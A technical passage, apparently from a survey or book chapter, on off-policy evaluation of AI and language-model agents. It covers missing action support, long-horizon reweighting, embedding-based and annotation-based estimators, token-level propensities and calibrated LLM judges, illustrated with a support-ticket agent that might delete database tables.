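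A simplified example shows how this can happen. At each step there are four logged situations, each with its own feature, and one situation U that never appears in the log. The features of U are half the sum of the other four, so its value must be half the sum of their values, which is twice their average. All four logged situations lead to U at the next step. The value of U at one step is therefore twice its value at the next. (In the real environment, U pays an immediate outcome that makes up the difference, but the log never shows it.)

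The target policy starts in U. If the average outcome in the logged situations at step ten is 1/1,024, the policy's value is 1, and if the average is zero, the value is zero. When individual outcomes are +1 or −1, telling these two cases apart takes about a million records. Each further step doubles the value that a given average implies, so it quadruples the number of records needed.

The example would be impossible if either missing assumption held. If U were in the log, the analyst could see its outcomes directly. Bellman completeness would require the update to turn every linear function into another linear function, but here it does so only for the correct one. Neither assumption is easy to check for a real system. For example, a log may look varied on every measured feature and still omit the one situation that determines the value.

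### Agents that read their whole transcript

A language-model agent usually chooses its next action after reading everything in its context (the task, its earlier commands and all the output). Liu and colleagues formalize the ADWM agents this way, making each action depend on the full interaction history. Because a transcript only grows, exactly one history leads to any given transcript. The occupancy ratio averages the trajectory weights of all histories that reach the same state, so with only one such history it equals the trajectory weight w₁:t, and Liu and Tang's method offers no improvement.

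Two runs with different transcripts can still leave the environment in the same state, with the same files on disk and the same rows in the database. If outcomes depend only on the environment's state and the action, reweighting by the occupancy ratio of that state remains valid. The ratio is hard to find because the flow equation needs π(a | x), the probability of an action given the state, but the agent's probabilities also depend on how it reached that state. For example, it may have read a warning not to touch the database in one of the two runs. To compute π(a | x), the analyst would need to know how often the target agent reaches the state with that warning in its context, which is part of what the analyst is trying to find out.

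A summary of the transcript can replace the full text if it keeps everything that affects the agent's next choice or the environment's response. When an agent is built to start each step from a short structured summary, that summary already contains everything that affects its choice, and its situations may recur often enough for occupancy ratios to help. When an agent reads the raw transcript, any summary is an approximation, and omitting a detail can bias the estimate.

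Weighting works badly in this case, but the lower bounds describe the worst environment consistent with their assumptions. Real software is more regular, so evaluating such an agent may still be possible. For example, a file-deletion command has much the same effect whatever preceded it. An analyst can benefit from this regularity only by building it into an outcome model or a simulator, and the estimate then depends on whether that model or simulator is right.

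### What methods for hidden states recover

Related work studies partially observed environments, in which a hidden state determines what happens but the agent sees only noisy signs of it. The observation alone is not Markov, and using the full history as the situation brings back the product of weights. Uehara, Kiyohara and colleagues proposed *future-dependent value functions* in 2022 to avoid this. Their method assigns a score g to what comes next in the log, rather than predicting value from the past, and chooses g so that its average in each hidden state equals that state's value under the target policy.

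Suppose a server is either healthy or broken, and the agent sees only a test result. The test passes 80 percent of the time on a healthy server and 30 percent on a broken one. The target policy would succeed with probability 0.9 from the healthy state and 0.4 from the broken one. Scoring a pass as 1.1 and a fail as 0.1 gives the right average in both:

0.8 × 1.1 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.9 and 0.3 × 1.1 + 0.7 × 0.1 = 0.4.

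In practice, the analyst knows neither the hidden states nor their values, and has to learn g from a version of the Bellman equation that uses only logged quantities:

E[ g(F) | H ] = E[ (π(A | O) / μ(A | O))·( Y + γ·g(F′) ) | H ].

Here O is the current observation, F is a short window of the log that begins with O, F′ is the window one step later, and H is a stretch of recent history. Comparing averages across different recent histories substitutes for observing the hidden state. Each equation contains one action ratio instead of a product of T ratios.

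The method needs future windows and recent histories that are informative enough to distinguish the hidden states. If the test passed 52 percent of the time on a healthy server and 50 percent on a broken one, the scores would have to be 12.9 and −12.1, so small errors in the data would have large effects. The guarantee also requires coverage and a completeness condition on the functions used for g and its critic. In the basic version, both policies choose actions from the current observation alone. The method can therefore avoid the exponential dependence on sequence length when an environment hides its state from an agent with little memory, but the basic version does not cover an agent that bases each choice on a long transcript.

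## Actions that never appear in the log

Estimators for long sequences, like the simpler ones, can fail when the log lacks actions that the new agent might take. Suppose the support company is considering another version of its agent, which can also delete a customer's damaged database table and rebuild it (action C). This version would choose A with probability 0.2, B with probability 0.7 and C with probability 0.1. The 1,000 logged tickets contain no evidence about C, because the agent that handled them never took it.

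### Two worlds, one log

Suppose C solves every ticket in one case and none in another, while A and B each have the same success rate in both cases. Since the logging agent never chooses C, any given log is equally probable in both. An estimator uses only the log, so its average estimate is also the same in both. But the new agent would solve 89 percent of tickets in the first case and 79 percent in the second, so that average must be off by at least 5 percentage points in one of them, no matter how many tickets are logged.

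To see how much the log leaves open in general, let U(x) be the set of actions that μ never takes in situation x. The value splits into two parts:

V(π) = E[ Σ_{a∉U(X)} π(a | X)·q(X, a) ] + E[ Σ_{a∈U(X)} π(a | X)·q(X, a) ].

An unlimited log would determine the first part. If every outcome lies between l and u, the second part can be anything from l·D to u·D, where

D = E[ Σ_{a∈U(X)} π(a | X) ]

is the share of the target policy's choices that have no support. Sachdeva, Su and Joachims (2020), in *Off-policy Bandits with Deficient Support*, call D the support divergence. The value therefore lies in a range of width (u − l)·D, and narrowing it takes assumptions that the log can't supply.

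For the tickets, the first part is 0.2 × 0.8 + 0.7 × 0.9 = 0.79 and D is 0.1. With outcomes between 0 and 1, the value lies in [0.79, 0.89]. (This takes the logged success rates as exact. Sampling error widens the range.)

That range is narrow only because the worst C can do is fail to solve a ticket. Suppose C could also permanently destroy data, which the company scores as −100. The range becomes [−9.21, 0.89], which is too wide to help decide whether to release the agent.

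An overseer deciding on a single proposed use of C is in a worse position, because A and B no longer dilute the uncertainty. The average outcome of C could be anywhere in the possible range, which is 0 to 1 in the mild case and −100 to 1 in the severe one.

### What the standard estimators assume about C

The usual estimators still return a single number, which amounts to assuming a success rate for C. Plain importance sampling in effect scores C as zero, so the estimate is (160 + 630)/1,000 = 0.79, the bottom of the range. If the company instead scores a solved ticket as 0 and an unsolved one as −1, zero is the best possible score. The estimate is then −0.11, which corresponds to a success rate of 0.89, the top of the range.

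| Estimator | Estimated success rate | Success rate assumed for C |
|---|---|---|
| Importance sampling, outcomes 0 and 1 | 0.79 | 0 |
| Importance sampling, outcomes −1 and 0 | 0.89 | 1 |
| Self-normalized importance sampling | 0.878 | 0.878 |
| Doubly robust, with a model that predicts 0.5 for C | 0.84 | 0.5 |

Self-normalization estimates the success rate of a different agent, one that never takes C and keeps A and B in the same proportions. The doubly robust estimator uses the outcome model's prediction for C, and the log has no outcomes for C to correct it. Its guarantee that either correct propensities or a correct outcome model is enough no longer holds, because even perfect propensities can't make up for a wrong prediction about C.

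Like propensity overfitting, these assumptions can lead someone to choose a bad policy. Sachdeva and colleagues give an example in which outcomes range from −1 to 0. Even with unlimited data, importance sampling may rank a policy worth −0.7 above one worth −0.1 if the worse policy takes unlogged actions at least 60 percent of the time.

They also prove that the expected average of the importance weights is 1 − D instead of 1, which helps analysts detect the problem. In the ticket log, the expected average is 0.9, which is below 1 by the probability of C. The check needs only the propensities of the logged actions, but it is noisy. With 1,000 tickets, the standard error of the average weight is about 0.064, so a shortfall of 0.1 could easily be chance. A company that still has the old agent's action probabilities can compute D directly.

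### Avoiding the gap or filling it

The company could forbid C. The self-normalized estimate of 0.878 would then apply to the agent the company runs, without any assumption about C. But the agent couldn't take C even where C is the best choice. Applying the same rule to every situation requires knowing which actions the old agent would never have taken in each one, so the company has to keep that agent available.

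A looser rule accepts any policy whose support divergence is below some limit κ. This caps the error from unlogged actions at (u − l)·κ, where u and l are the highest and lowest possible outcomes. If outcomes range from 0 to 1, κ = 0.1 keeps that error to at most 0.1. If the lowest possible outcome is −100 instead, κ must be just under 0.001 for the same limit on error.

The alternative is to guess the missing outcomes. Assuming the worst possible outcome gives a valid lower bound on the value, provided the company knows what that outcome is. A regression model's prediction is more useful, but only if it is accurate for an action that was not in the model's training data.

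Sachdeva and colleagues compared these responses on an image classification dataset and a credit-card fraud dataset, removing from the log every action with a propensity below 1 percent. They measured how good the resulting policies were, rather than how accurate the estimates were. Forbidding unlogged actions did badly, probably because it often ruled out the best action. Limiting the support divergence and using a doubly robust estimator both did well. When they withheld some of the regression model's inputs, the doubly robust approach did much worse, while limiting the support divergence was unaffected because it doesn't use that model.

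An analyst can take a middle course between assuming the worst and trusting a model by assuming only that similar cases have similar average outcomes. Khan, Saveski and Ugander (2023), in *Off-policy evaluation beyond overlap*, limit how fast the average outcome can change as the case changes, and compute the highest and lowest values consistent with that limit. Suppose an agent's log covers repairs to tables of up to 10 gigabytes, with a success rate of 0.9 at that size. If the rate can change by at most 0.02 per gigabyte, the rate for a 15-gigabyte table must be between 0.8 and 1. In two partly simulated examples, their bounds contained the true value and were narrower than bounds computed without the assumption.

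The analyst has to choose the limit and can't use the log to check that it holds where there are no records. The assumption is reasonable for table sizes but less so for deletions, since one command can delete a test table and a nearly identical one can delete a customer's only copy of their data.

### Borrowing evidence from similar actions

If C has never been tried but resembles actions that have, their outcomes may be informative about it. Saito and Joachims (2022), in *Off-Policy Evaluation for Large Action Spaces via Embeddings*, build an estimator on this idea. An embedding, e, is a description of an action, such as a film's genre or a product's category and price. Their estimator, marginalized inverse propensity scoring (MIPS), weights each record by how common its embedding is under the two policies:

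V̂_MIPS = (1/n) Σᵢ Yᵢ · p(eᵢ | Xᵢ, π) / p(eᵢ | Xᵢ, μ),

where p(e | x, π) = Σₐ p(e | x, a)·π(a | x) is the probability that the target policy picks an action with embedding e.

In their toy example, the logging policy takes three actions with probabilities 0, 0.2 and 0.8, and the target policy takes them with probabilities 0.2, 0.8 and 0. Ordinary importance sampling can't weight the first action at all, and the second has a weight of 4. But each action can produce any of three embeddings, so all three embeddings appear in the log. Their weights are 1.5, 0.56 and 1.2, and the estimate is unbiased if two conditions hold:

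- *Common embedding support.* Every embedding that the target policy might produce has a positive probability under the logging policy.
- *No direct effect.* The action influences the outcome only through its embedding.

The estimate relies on the no-direct-effect condition in place of the missing evidence. Suppose the company describes each ticket action only by who makes the change, a human (A) or the agent (B and C). The agent makes the change on 80 percent of tickets under the new policy and 10 percent in the log, so each B ticket gets a weight of 8 and the estimate is 0.88. This is correct if C succeeds as often as B, but 9 percentage points too high if C always fails.

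A more detailed description would distinguish deleting a table from patching it, but then no logged ticket would share C's embedding, and the log would again have no data for estimating C's value. The description has to be coarse enough to group C with logged actions, yet complete enough to include everything that affects the outcome. *Doubly Robust Estimator for Off-Policy Evaluation with Large Action Spaces* (2023) argues that the no-direct-effect condition usually fails in practice because a perfect embedding is hard to find. Very fine-grained embeddings also make MIPS almost the same as ordinary importance sampling, with the same extreme variance, as *Off-Policy Evaluation for Large Action Spaces via Conjunct Effect Modeling* (2023) notes.

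Saito and Joachims tested MIPS on simulated data in which the action affected the outcome only through its embedding. With 10,000 records, importance sampling had 1.4 times the mean squared error of MIPS for 10 actions and 12.4 times for 5,000. In another test, up to 900 of the 1,000 actions had no chance of appearing in the log. This did not affect MIPS when it used the true embedding weights. With estimated weights, MIPS became less accurate as more actions went missing, though it still mostly beat the direct method, importance sampling and the doubly robust estimator.

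Leaving out some of the embedding can reduce error. When the researchers described actions with 20 features, the error was lowest with four of them withheld, because the lower variance outweighed the added bias. They also tested MIPS on real records from a fashion site with 240 items. A version that selects features automatically beat importance sampling in about 80 percent of runs, while the version without selection did about as well as importance sampling. The logging policy chose items uniformly at random, so every item had support, and the test shows how MIPS performs with many actions but not with missing ones.

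### Asking people what would have happened

A company that has no evidence about C might ask its database engineers what they think C would do. *Counterfactual-Augmented Importance Sampling for Semi-Offline Policy Evaluation* (Tang and Wiens, 2023) studies how to add such judgments to a log. An annotator looks at a logged case and estimates the outcome that a different action would have produced.

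Adding each annotation to the log as a new record biases the estimate, even when the annotations are perfect. Tang and Wiens give an example with two equally common situations. The outcome is always 1 in the good situation and always 0 in the bad one, so every policy is worth 0.5. The log has one record from each, and an annotator correctly adds that another action would also have produced 1 in the good situation. The enlarged log has two records from the good situation and one from the bad, so a policy that takes the annotated action half the time in the good situation appears to be worth 2/3.

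Their remedy is to divide each original record's weight between its logged outcome and its annotations, so that the situations keep their original frequencies. If annotators have scored every alternative and the weight is divided equally, the estimator is

V̂ = (1/n) Σᵢ [ π(Aᵢ | Xᵢ)·Yᵢ + Σ_{a≠Aᵢ} π(a | Xᵢ)·gᵢ(a) ],

where gᵢ(a) is the annotated outcome of action a in case i. Take a ticket that a human solved. If an engineer gives the agent's own fix a 0.9 chance of success and a rebuild a 0.3 chance, the ticket contributes 0.2 × 1 + 0.7 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.3 = 0.86.

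The estimate is unbiased if the annotations are right on average and cover every action that the target policy might take. Real outcomes dilute the annotators' errors about logged actions, but errors about an unlogged action enter the estimate undiluted, weighted by how often the target policy takes that action. If C has a 1 percent chance of causing a loss scored as −100 and the engineers overlook it, they overrate C by about 1 point, and the estimate is about 0.1 too high. The method combines the engineers' judgment of C with the logged evidence about A and B in the right proportions, but it adds no evidence about C.

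Annotation is harder in tasks with several steps, because annotators have to predict the total outcome if the target policy took over after the alternative action. Tang and Wiens tested this in a simulator of sepsis treatment, with 50 logs of 1,000 episodes each.

| Method | Root mean squared error | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Per-decision importance sampling, no annotations | 0.113 | 0.596 |
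| Annotations added as new records | 0.128 | 0.089 |
| Reweighted, ideal annotations | 0.013 | 0.995 |
| Reweighted, annotations assume the logging policy continues | 0.070 | 0.961 |
| The same, after a model-based correction | 0.028 | 0.979 |

The reweighted estimates were better than those without annotations even when the annotations answered a slightly different question. But the simulator supplied the annotations, so the test doesn't show how well real clinicians would do.

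Mandyam, Tang and colleagues (2024) show in *CANDOR* that poor annotations can be worse than none. They compared using annotations in a doubly robust estimator to train the outcome model, to compute the correction, or to do both. Using them only to train the outcome model was the most robust, because real outcomes then correct the model's errors. They prove that this version is unbiased even when the annotations are biased. But the proof assumes ordinary support, so the guarantee doesn't apply to C, which has no real outcomes in the log.

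Mandyam and colleagues also tried annotations from a language model, OpenAI's o1, on real hospital records. They used records of patients without kidney disease to evaluate how doctors dose potassium for patients with it. With 100 annotations, the version that used them only in the outcome model had the lowest error. Tang and Wiens's estimator had the highest, which suggests that o1's annotations were inaccurate.

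### Agents that always make the same choice

An action can lack support in one situation even if the agent often takes it in others. If the agent always takes the same action in a given situation, every other action has a propensity of zero there. A language model behaves this way under greedy decoding, in which it always picks the most probable next token (a word or part of a word).

Suppose the old and new agents are both deterministic and agree on 70 percent of tickets, and the old agent solved 85 percent of those. The new agent's success rate is between 0.7 × 0.85 = 0.595 and 0.595 + 0.3 = 0.895. The log contains no evidence about how the new agent would do on the other 30 percent, unless the analyst assumes that those tickets resemble others where the old agent took the action the new agent would choose.

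Token probabilities can hide the fact that an action never appears in the log. A model might give the text of B a probability of 0.6 and that of A a probability of 0.4, but under greedy decoding it always chooses B, so the propensities are 1 and 0. If the target policy chooses each action half the time, half of its choices lack support. An analyst who used 0.6 as B's propensity would get an average weight of 0.83 and conclude that only a sixth of the choices lack support. Liu and colleagues used greedy decoding to generate the logs for their tests of language-model agents, and acknowledge that the token probabilities they gave to the weighting methods were only stand-ins for the propensities. Sampling the output at random avoids exact zeros, but *The Replay Gap* (2026) notes that one model may still give most of another's text actions a probability near zero.

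Randomness in users' behavior can sometimes substitute for randomness in the logging policy. *Off-Policy Evaluation for Ranking Policies under Deterministic Logging Policies* (Tanaka, Muroi and colleagues, 2026) considers a website that always shows a given user the same ranked list. With three items there are six possible lists, and five of them never appear in the log, so ordinary importance sampling scores them as zero. But users don't always click the same item, so the researchers weight each item by the probability of a click on it under the new policy divided by the probability under the old one.

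In their example, these weights are 0.69, 0.78 and 2.4, although the old policy showed only one list. The method requires every item that users might click under the new policy to have some chance of a click under the old one. It also assumes that what happens after a click, such as a purchase, doesn't depend on the rest of the list. The click probabilities usually have to come from a model, which must predict clicks on lists that nobody has seen. An agent that executes one command at a time has no equivalent of these clicks, because no one else chooses among its alternatives. The more direct solution is to randomize some of the agent's choices.

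### Comparing agents that share an untried action

*Counterfactual Tool Ranking under Utility, Cost, and Privilege Constraints* (Li, 2026) studies missing support in logs of an agent's tool calls. It is a September 2026 working paper by a Microsoft author and has not been peer reviewed. The main tests use eleven simulated workplace tools for reading documents, closing tickets and applying discounts. At each decision, the system removes the calls the user has no permission to make, then chooses one of the rest or does nothing. The usual logging policy chose the lowest-cost usable call 70 percent of the time and otherwise chose at random, and the log recorded the exact probabilities. The score rewarded success and subtracted costs and a large penalty for unsafe results. Li also ran each candidate policy in fresh copies of the environment to find its true average score.

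In the first version of the study, the doubly robust estimator had the lowest average error in all nine conditions. But the direct method was at a disadvantage because it predicted success and unsafe outcomes, then subtracted each call's list price, even though some failed calls cost nothing. Li added a direct method that predicted the complete score. With linear models, its average error was 0.0139, compared with 0.0272 for the doubly robust estimator. When the environment changed after training, the direct method's error was 0.0948 and the doubly robust estimator's was 0.0227, because the outcome model was out of date but the correction used records from the changed environment. The doubly robust estimator also had lower error in the other four settings, by smaller margins. These results fit the earlier benchmarks, in which the better method depended on how good the outcome model was.

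In another condition, the logging policy never used three of the tools, including the versions of the ticket and discount tools that check the rules before changing anything. Two hand-written policies relied on these tools, and Li reports their values as not identified instead of using a model to predict them. Policies learned from this log couldn't use the three tools. The one learned by direct prediction had an average score of 0.36, compared with 0.51 when the log covered every tool. Forbidding untried actions can make an agent worse, because they aren't always the dangerous ones.

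Li's most useful result for an overseer concerns the difference between two policies. For a new policy π and a baseline ρ, the difference in value is

V(π) − V(ρ) = E[ Σₐ (π(a | X) − ρ(a | X))·q(X, a) ].

If both policies take an unlogged action with the same probability in every situation, its unknown outcome cancels. Otherwise, the difference lies in a range of width

W = (u − l)·E[ Σ_{a∈U(X)} |π(a | X) − ρ(a | X)| ].

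The proof again uses two worlds. In the first, each unlogged action has whichever extreme outcome favors π over ρ, and in the second it has the opposite extreme. Both worlds fit the log, but π's value minus ρ's is exactly W higher in the first than in the second.

Suppose the company has a second candidate that would choose A with probability 0.5, B with probability 0.4 and C with probability 0.1. Its success rate lies in [0.76, 0.86], which overlaps the first candidate's range of [0.79, 0.89]. But both candidates choose C equally often, so the first is better by 0.3 × 0.9 − 0.3 × 0.8 = 0.03, whatever C's score. If C can score −100, the company would still know which candidate is better, but not whether either is safe. If the second candidate chose C only 4 percent of the time, the range of possible differences between the two would be 0.06 wide if C scores between 0 and 1, and 6.06 wide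 if C can score as low as −100.

The cancellation doesn't help when comparing a new agent with the one that produced the log, which is the most common comparison. The logging agent never takes an unlogged action, so nothing cancels if the new agent takes one. The result is useful for comparing two candidates, or for comparing a new agent with a production agent when the log comes from a more restricted system.

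Li turns the result into a rule called disagreement fallback. The system uses the new policy's choice if the baseline chooses the same action or if the log supports both choices. Otherwise it uses the baseline's choice. The gain over the baseline then never depends on an unlogged action, but the combined policy keeps any risks the baseline has.

To test this rule, Li used 1,930 tasks from the Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard, a public benchmark in which a system must pick the right function for a request or recognize that none fits. The correct answers were available, so Li could simulate a log without running any functions, by revealing the score of one randomly chosen option per task. The baseline matched words in the request to words in the function descriptions.

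In five runs, Li removed support for about a quarter of the functions, and neither the new policy's value nor the baseline's could be determined in any of them. For a learned policy, the gain over the baseline was uncertain by 0.13 on average, on a scale from −1 to 1. Replacing the learned policy's unsupported choices with doing nothing raised the uncertainty to 0.21, because the baseline still made unsupported choices, which no longer canceled out. Disagreement fallback reduced the uncertainty to zero in all five runs.

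Sampling error was still large because each test set had only 57 to 132 tasks. Li also used conservative confidence bounds. The lower bound on the gain was never above zero in any of the 15 runs on the public data, including those without missing support, so the method did not certify any improvement.

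## When each action is a piece of free text

So far, the ticket agent's actions have had simple labels, but an agent built on a language model writes text, such as a message to a colleague or a command for a server. Two tickets rarely get identical text, so the log seldom contains the exact action a new agent would take.

### The propensity of a response

A language model writes one token at a time and computes a probability for every possible next token, given the text so far. The propensity of a response y with L tokens is the product of these probabilities:

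μ(y | x) = Πₖ μ(yₖ | x, y₁, …, yₖ₋₁), with k running from 1 to L.

To find the probability of the same response under a new model, the analyst feeds it the logged text and reads off the probability it gives each token. This is called teacher forcing. The importance weight is then

w = exp( log π(y | x) − log μ(y | x) ),

and the earlier estimators apply with the whole response as one action.

In practice, these weights are rarely usable. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 10¹⁰⁰ possible responses of 20 tokens, so exact repeats are rare except for very short or formulaic text. Small differences between the models also multiply from token to token. If a new model gives each token of its own responses a probability 3 percent higher than the old model would, a 200-token response is about 370 times as probable under the new model, and a 500-token response 2.6 million times. Some training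 methods adjust the weights for length to keep them moderate. *VESPO* (2026), a paper on training language models, notes that this introduces bias, because a short and a long response with the same average ratio per token get the same weight even though their true weights differ.

The probabilities are often unavailable. When Landesberg and Narayan (2025) wrote *Causal Judge Evaluation*, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google did not support teacher forcing for their chat models. The researchers found only one host of open models that supported it reliably.

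Probabilities can be wrong even when they are available. *Stabilizing Reinforcement Learning with LLMs* (2025) treats the software that generates responses and the software that trains the model as two different policies, although both run the same model. Landesberg and Narayan checked for this kind of error by comparing a model with a copy that differed only in its random seed. Every weight should have been 1 and the effective sample size 100 percent of the log, but they measured 26 percent.

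### Shrinking the set of actions

One way to avoid these problems is to evaluate a smaller choice than the full text. *Offline Policy Evaluation of Multi-Turn LLM Health Coaching with Real Users* (2025) treats each turn of a conversation as a choice of tool and style. The researchers could fit propensities for these choices, and capping the weights at 50 affected at most 0.29 percent of them. They don't claim to estimate the long-run value of a coaching policy. The ticket company could similarly classify every response as A or B, provided the exact wording of a fix doesn't affect whether it works.

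An early study of logged human preferences used a short list of candidate responses instead. Bhargava, Jain and colleagues (2024), in *Off-Policy Evaluation from Logged Human Feedback*, asked whether people's rankings of one model's responses could be reused to judge another model. They defined a policy's value as the probability that its top response is also the one people prefer. They improved on ordinary importance sampling mainly by weighting the *set* of responses a person saw, ignoring the order in which the model had ranked them. This is valid if the person's preference depends only on which responses are in the set.

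In the language model test, the researchers used 500 prompts with seven existing responses each. Phi-3 was the logging policy, and they evaluated mixtures of Phi-3 and Llama 3. Ordinary importance sampling had the largest error at every list length, and weighting by sets did best for lists of more than two. But the researchers had rescaled each model's probabilities to sum to 1 over the seven responses. This guaranteed that the log covered everything the target policy could choose, whereas a real new model would usually write a response that wasn't among the seven.

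### When only the outcome is missing

Sometimes the analyst has only a log, for example because the new model isn't available. More often, the analyst can prompt the new model to see what it would do. Landesberg and Narayan point out that generating text takes few resources, while judging its quality can take many.

An overseer is usually in this position. The agent has written a command and is waiting for approval, so the action is known and only its outcome is missing. The company can also give a candidate agent the 1,000 logged tickets and collect its proposals without executing any of them. If Ãᵢ is the new proposal for ticket i, the direct method becomes

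V̂ = (1/n) Σᵢ q̂(Xᵢ, Ãᵢ).

This avoids summing over all possible responses, but q̂ still has to predict the outcomes of unexecuted proposals. The approach also covers only one action per ticket. The agent's second command depends on the output of its first, so evaluating a longer task without execution requires a simulator such as the one Liu and colleagues built.

### Fresh responses against reweighted logs

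Landesberg and Narayan compared the two approaches on 4,961 prompts from Chatbot Arena, a site where people chat with anonymous language models. The logging policy was Llama 3.3 70B. The other four policies were a copy of it, the same model with a different system prompt, the larger Llama 3.1 405B, and a model instructed to give poor, confusing answers.

OpenAI's GPT-5 scored every response, and the researchers treated these scores as the true labels. The results therefore measure agreement with GPT-5, not with people. A much smaller model, GPT-4.1 nano, acted as the judge at about a sixteenth of the cost. The estimators could use all the judge's scores and between 5 and 100 percent of the true labels. The researchers ran each of 13 estimators 1,250 times, varying the number of prompts and labels.

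The table shows how often each method ranked two policies correctly, where guessing would give 50 percent. It also shows the root mean squared error on a scale from 0 to 1, calculated without the unhelpful policy.

| Method | Responses used | Pairs ranked correctly | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-normalized importance sampling | Logged | 38.3% | 0.160 |
| The same, with stabilized weights | Logged | 47.1% | 0.025 |
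| Doubly robust, raw weights | Both | 78.3% | 0.046 |
| Doubly robust, stabilized weights | Both | 94.1% | 0.026 |
| Direct, uncalibrated judge | Fresh | 90.9% | 0.083 |
| Direct, calibrated judge | Fresh | 94.4% | 0.026 |

Even with stabilized weights, importance sampling produced rankings no better than chance, although the researchers had expected stabilizing to make the method work. They fitted two functions of the judge's score, one that never decreases as the score rises and one that never increases, and replaced the weights with the combination of the two that gave the estimate the lowest variance. This raised the effective sample size from under 1 percent of the log to between 82 and 95 percent for the three policies that really differed from the logging policy.

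The effective sample size rose because the weights had become nearly equal. When the effective sample size is 95 percent, the standard deviation of the weights is about 0.22, so the estimate for any policy can differ from the log's average by at most 0.22 standard deviations of the outcome. This limit probably also explains the low error of 0.025, since the policies other than the unhelpful one had similar true values. An estimator that gave every policy the log's average would have equal weights and could also have a low error, but it could not rank the policies.

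The doubly robust correction normally compares a prediction with a real outcome. In this experiment, it compared two versions of the calibrated judge, one fitted on all the labels and one on part of them, so the log could add little to the direct estimate. The experiment therefore doesn't show whether a correction based on real outcomes would help.

### Even weights and poor coverage

Equal weights don't show that the log covers the new agent's actions. Suppose a new ticket agent would delete and rebuild the database table (action C) on 90 percent of tickets and otherwise behave like the logging agent. Since the log has no examples of C, every logged ticket has a weight of 0.1. Because the weights are equal, the effective sample size is the full 1,000, yet the log has no data on nine tenths of the new agent's actions. The only warning sign is the low average weight, and self-normalization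 would hide it by rescaling every weight to 1.

Landesberg and Narayan derive a lower bound on the standard error that takes account of coverage. Choose a region of responses that are typical of the target policy. Let α be the share of the target policy's responses in that region and β the share of logged responses there. The weights inside the region must average α/β, so their squares contribute at least β·(α/β)² = α²/β to the mean squared weight. If outcomes in the region have a standard deviation of at least σ, then

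SE ≥ σ · (α/√(βn)) · √(1 + χ²),

where χ² is the variance of the weights inside the region divided by their squared average.

With 5,000 records, α = 0.9, σ = 0.2 and equal weights inside the region, the bound is 0.003 if the region is as common in the log as it is under the target policy. If only 1 percent of the records fall in the region, the bound is 0.025, because just 50 records represent most of what the target policy would write. The proof uses the true importance weights. Stabilized weights can bring the standard error below the bound, but only by biasing the estimate.

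The coverage diagnostic estimates β in three steps:

1. Generate responses from the target policy and compute how improbable the target finds each one, averaged over its tokens.
2. Set a threshold that 90 percent of these responses fall below.
3. Report the share of logged responses that also fall below it.

Landesberg and Narayan recommend against relying on logged data if this share is below 70 percent. They chose this limit for detecting differences of about 0.02 with around 5,000 records.

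| Policy | Raw effective sample size | After stabilizing | Coverage | Standard error multiplied by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copy of the logging policy | 26.2% | 99.0% | 79.6% | 1.9 |
| Different system prompt | 0.6% | 95.4% | 49.4% | 60.5 |
| Larger model | 0.7% | 82.1% | 19.0% | 23.8 |
| Unhelpful | 0.4% | 84.6% | 25.6% | 37.6 |

Only the copy passes, and even its coverage was not the 90 percent it should have been. The researchers attribute importance sampling's failure to both unreliable token probabilities and poor coverage, and say they can't cleanly separate the two.

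Their own bound suggests that the large multipliers in the last column come mainly from unequal weights inside the region, not from low coverage. Coverage enters the formula through α/√β, which is only 1.3 for the different system prompt and 2.1 for the larger model. The different system prompt has the best coverage of the three changed policies but the largest multiplier, so a log could pass the 70 percent test and still be useless. The effective sample size of the *raw* weights was a correct warning of this, but stabilizing the weights removed it.

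A simulation with exact probabilities isolated the effect of text length. For medium and large differences between the policies, coverage fell from above 80 percent at 25 tokens to below 1 percent at 400, and the error of importance sampling grew from about 0.02 to 0.5. The direct method's error stayed near 0.01. The outcome depended only on the first token, so an analyst who knew this could have dropped the later ratios, as per-decision weighting does. With real text, it is rarely so clear which parts matter.

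### Calibrating a cheap judge

The direct method in these tests uses the judge's score as a surrogate, a cheap measurement that stands in for the true outcome. A judge may rate responses too generously or reward length, so Landesberg and Narayan first calibrate it:

1. Take a sample of the logging policy's responses with both a judge score S and a true label Y.
2. Fit a function f that predicts the label from the score. The simplest version requires only that f never fall as the score rises. The version that ranked policies best also takes the response's length into account.
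3. Generate responses from the new policy, score them with the judge, and average f over them.

If responses that the judge scores at 0.9 have true labels averaging 0.7, f converts 0.9 into 0.7. Using all the prompts, with true labels for 5 percent of them, this method ranked 99 percent of policy pairs correctly. It cost about $4 for five policies, compared with $55 for labeling everything. Calibration mattered even more for estimating each policy's value than for ranking. The 95 percent confidence intervals from raw judge scores never contained the true value in 50 repetitions. Intervals that corrected for the judge's bias and allowed for the uncertainty in f contained it about 95 percent of the time.

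The calibration may not hold for a new policy, even on the same prompts, because the new policy may write in a style that the judge overrates. The resulting error is exactly

E_π[Y] − E_π[f(S)] = E_π[Y − f(S)],

the average difference between the true label and the calibrated score on the *new* policy's responses. The transport test estimates this average from a small labeled sample of those responses and checks whether it could be zero. The researchers recommend 50 to 200 labels per policy.

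The copy, the different system prompt and the larger model all passed. The unhelpful policy failed with an average difference of −0.31, meaning the calibrated judge rated its responses 0.31 too high on average. Landesberg and Narayan's rule is not to report a level for such a policy until someone recalibrates the judge for it. The policy still ranked last, so a company that wanted only a ranking would still have placed it correctly. In a separate test on programming tasks, GPT-4o mini also failed when it judged its own code, with an average difference of −0.065. An overseer who uses the same model as agent and judge should expect this kind of error.

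A pass is weaker evidence than a failure. With 100 labels and a standard deviation of 0.2 in the differences, the test would miss an average error of 0.04 about half the time. The test also checks only the average, so a judge that overrates destructive commands could pass if it underrates enough harmless ones. Checking the differences separately at each level of the judge's score would catch some of these cases, but it needs more labels.

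### What the test costs when labels require execution

GPT-5 can label a chat response by reading it, but the true outcome of a command is what happens when someone runs it. The ticket company can calibrate a judge without executing anything new because its 1,000 logged tickets already have outcomes. The transport test, however, needs outcomes for the *new* agent's proposals, so the company would have to execute 50 to 200 of them and repeat this for each new version. If the new agent sometimes deletes tables, executing a representative sample may delete some.

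Landesberg and Narayan's method assumes that every kind of response has some chance of getting a true label. If the company executed only the proposals it can undo, irreversible commands would have no chance of getting one. The test would then have a gap in support, as the log does, and a pass would apply only to reversible commands.

Running the commands on a copy of the database gives real outcomes if the copy behaves like the original. Having an engineer label the proposed commands is even safer, but that tests whether the judge agrees with the engineer, and both could misjudge the same command.

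### Matching responses by meaning

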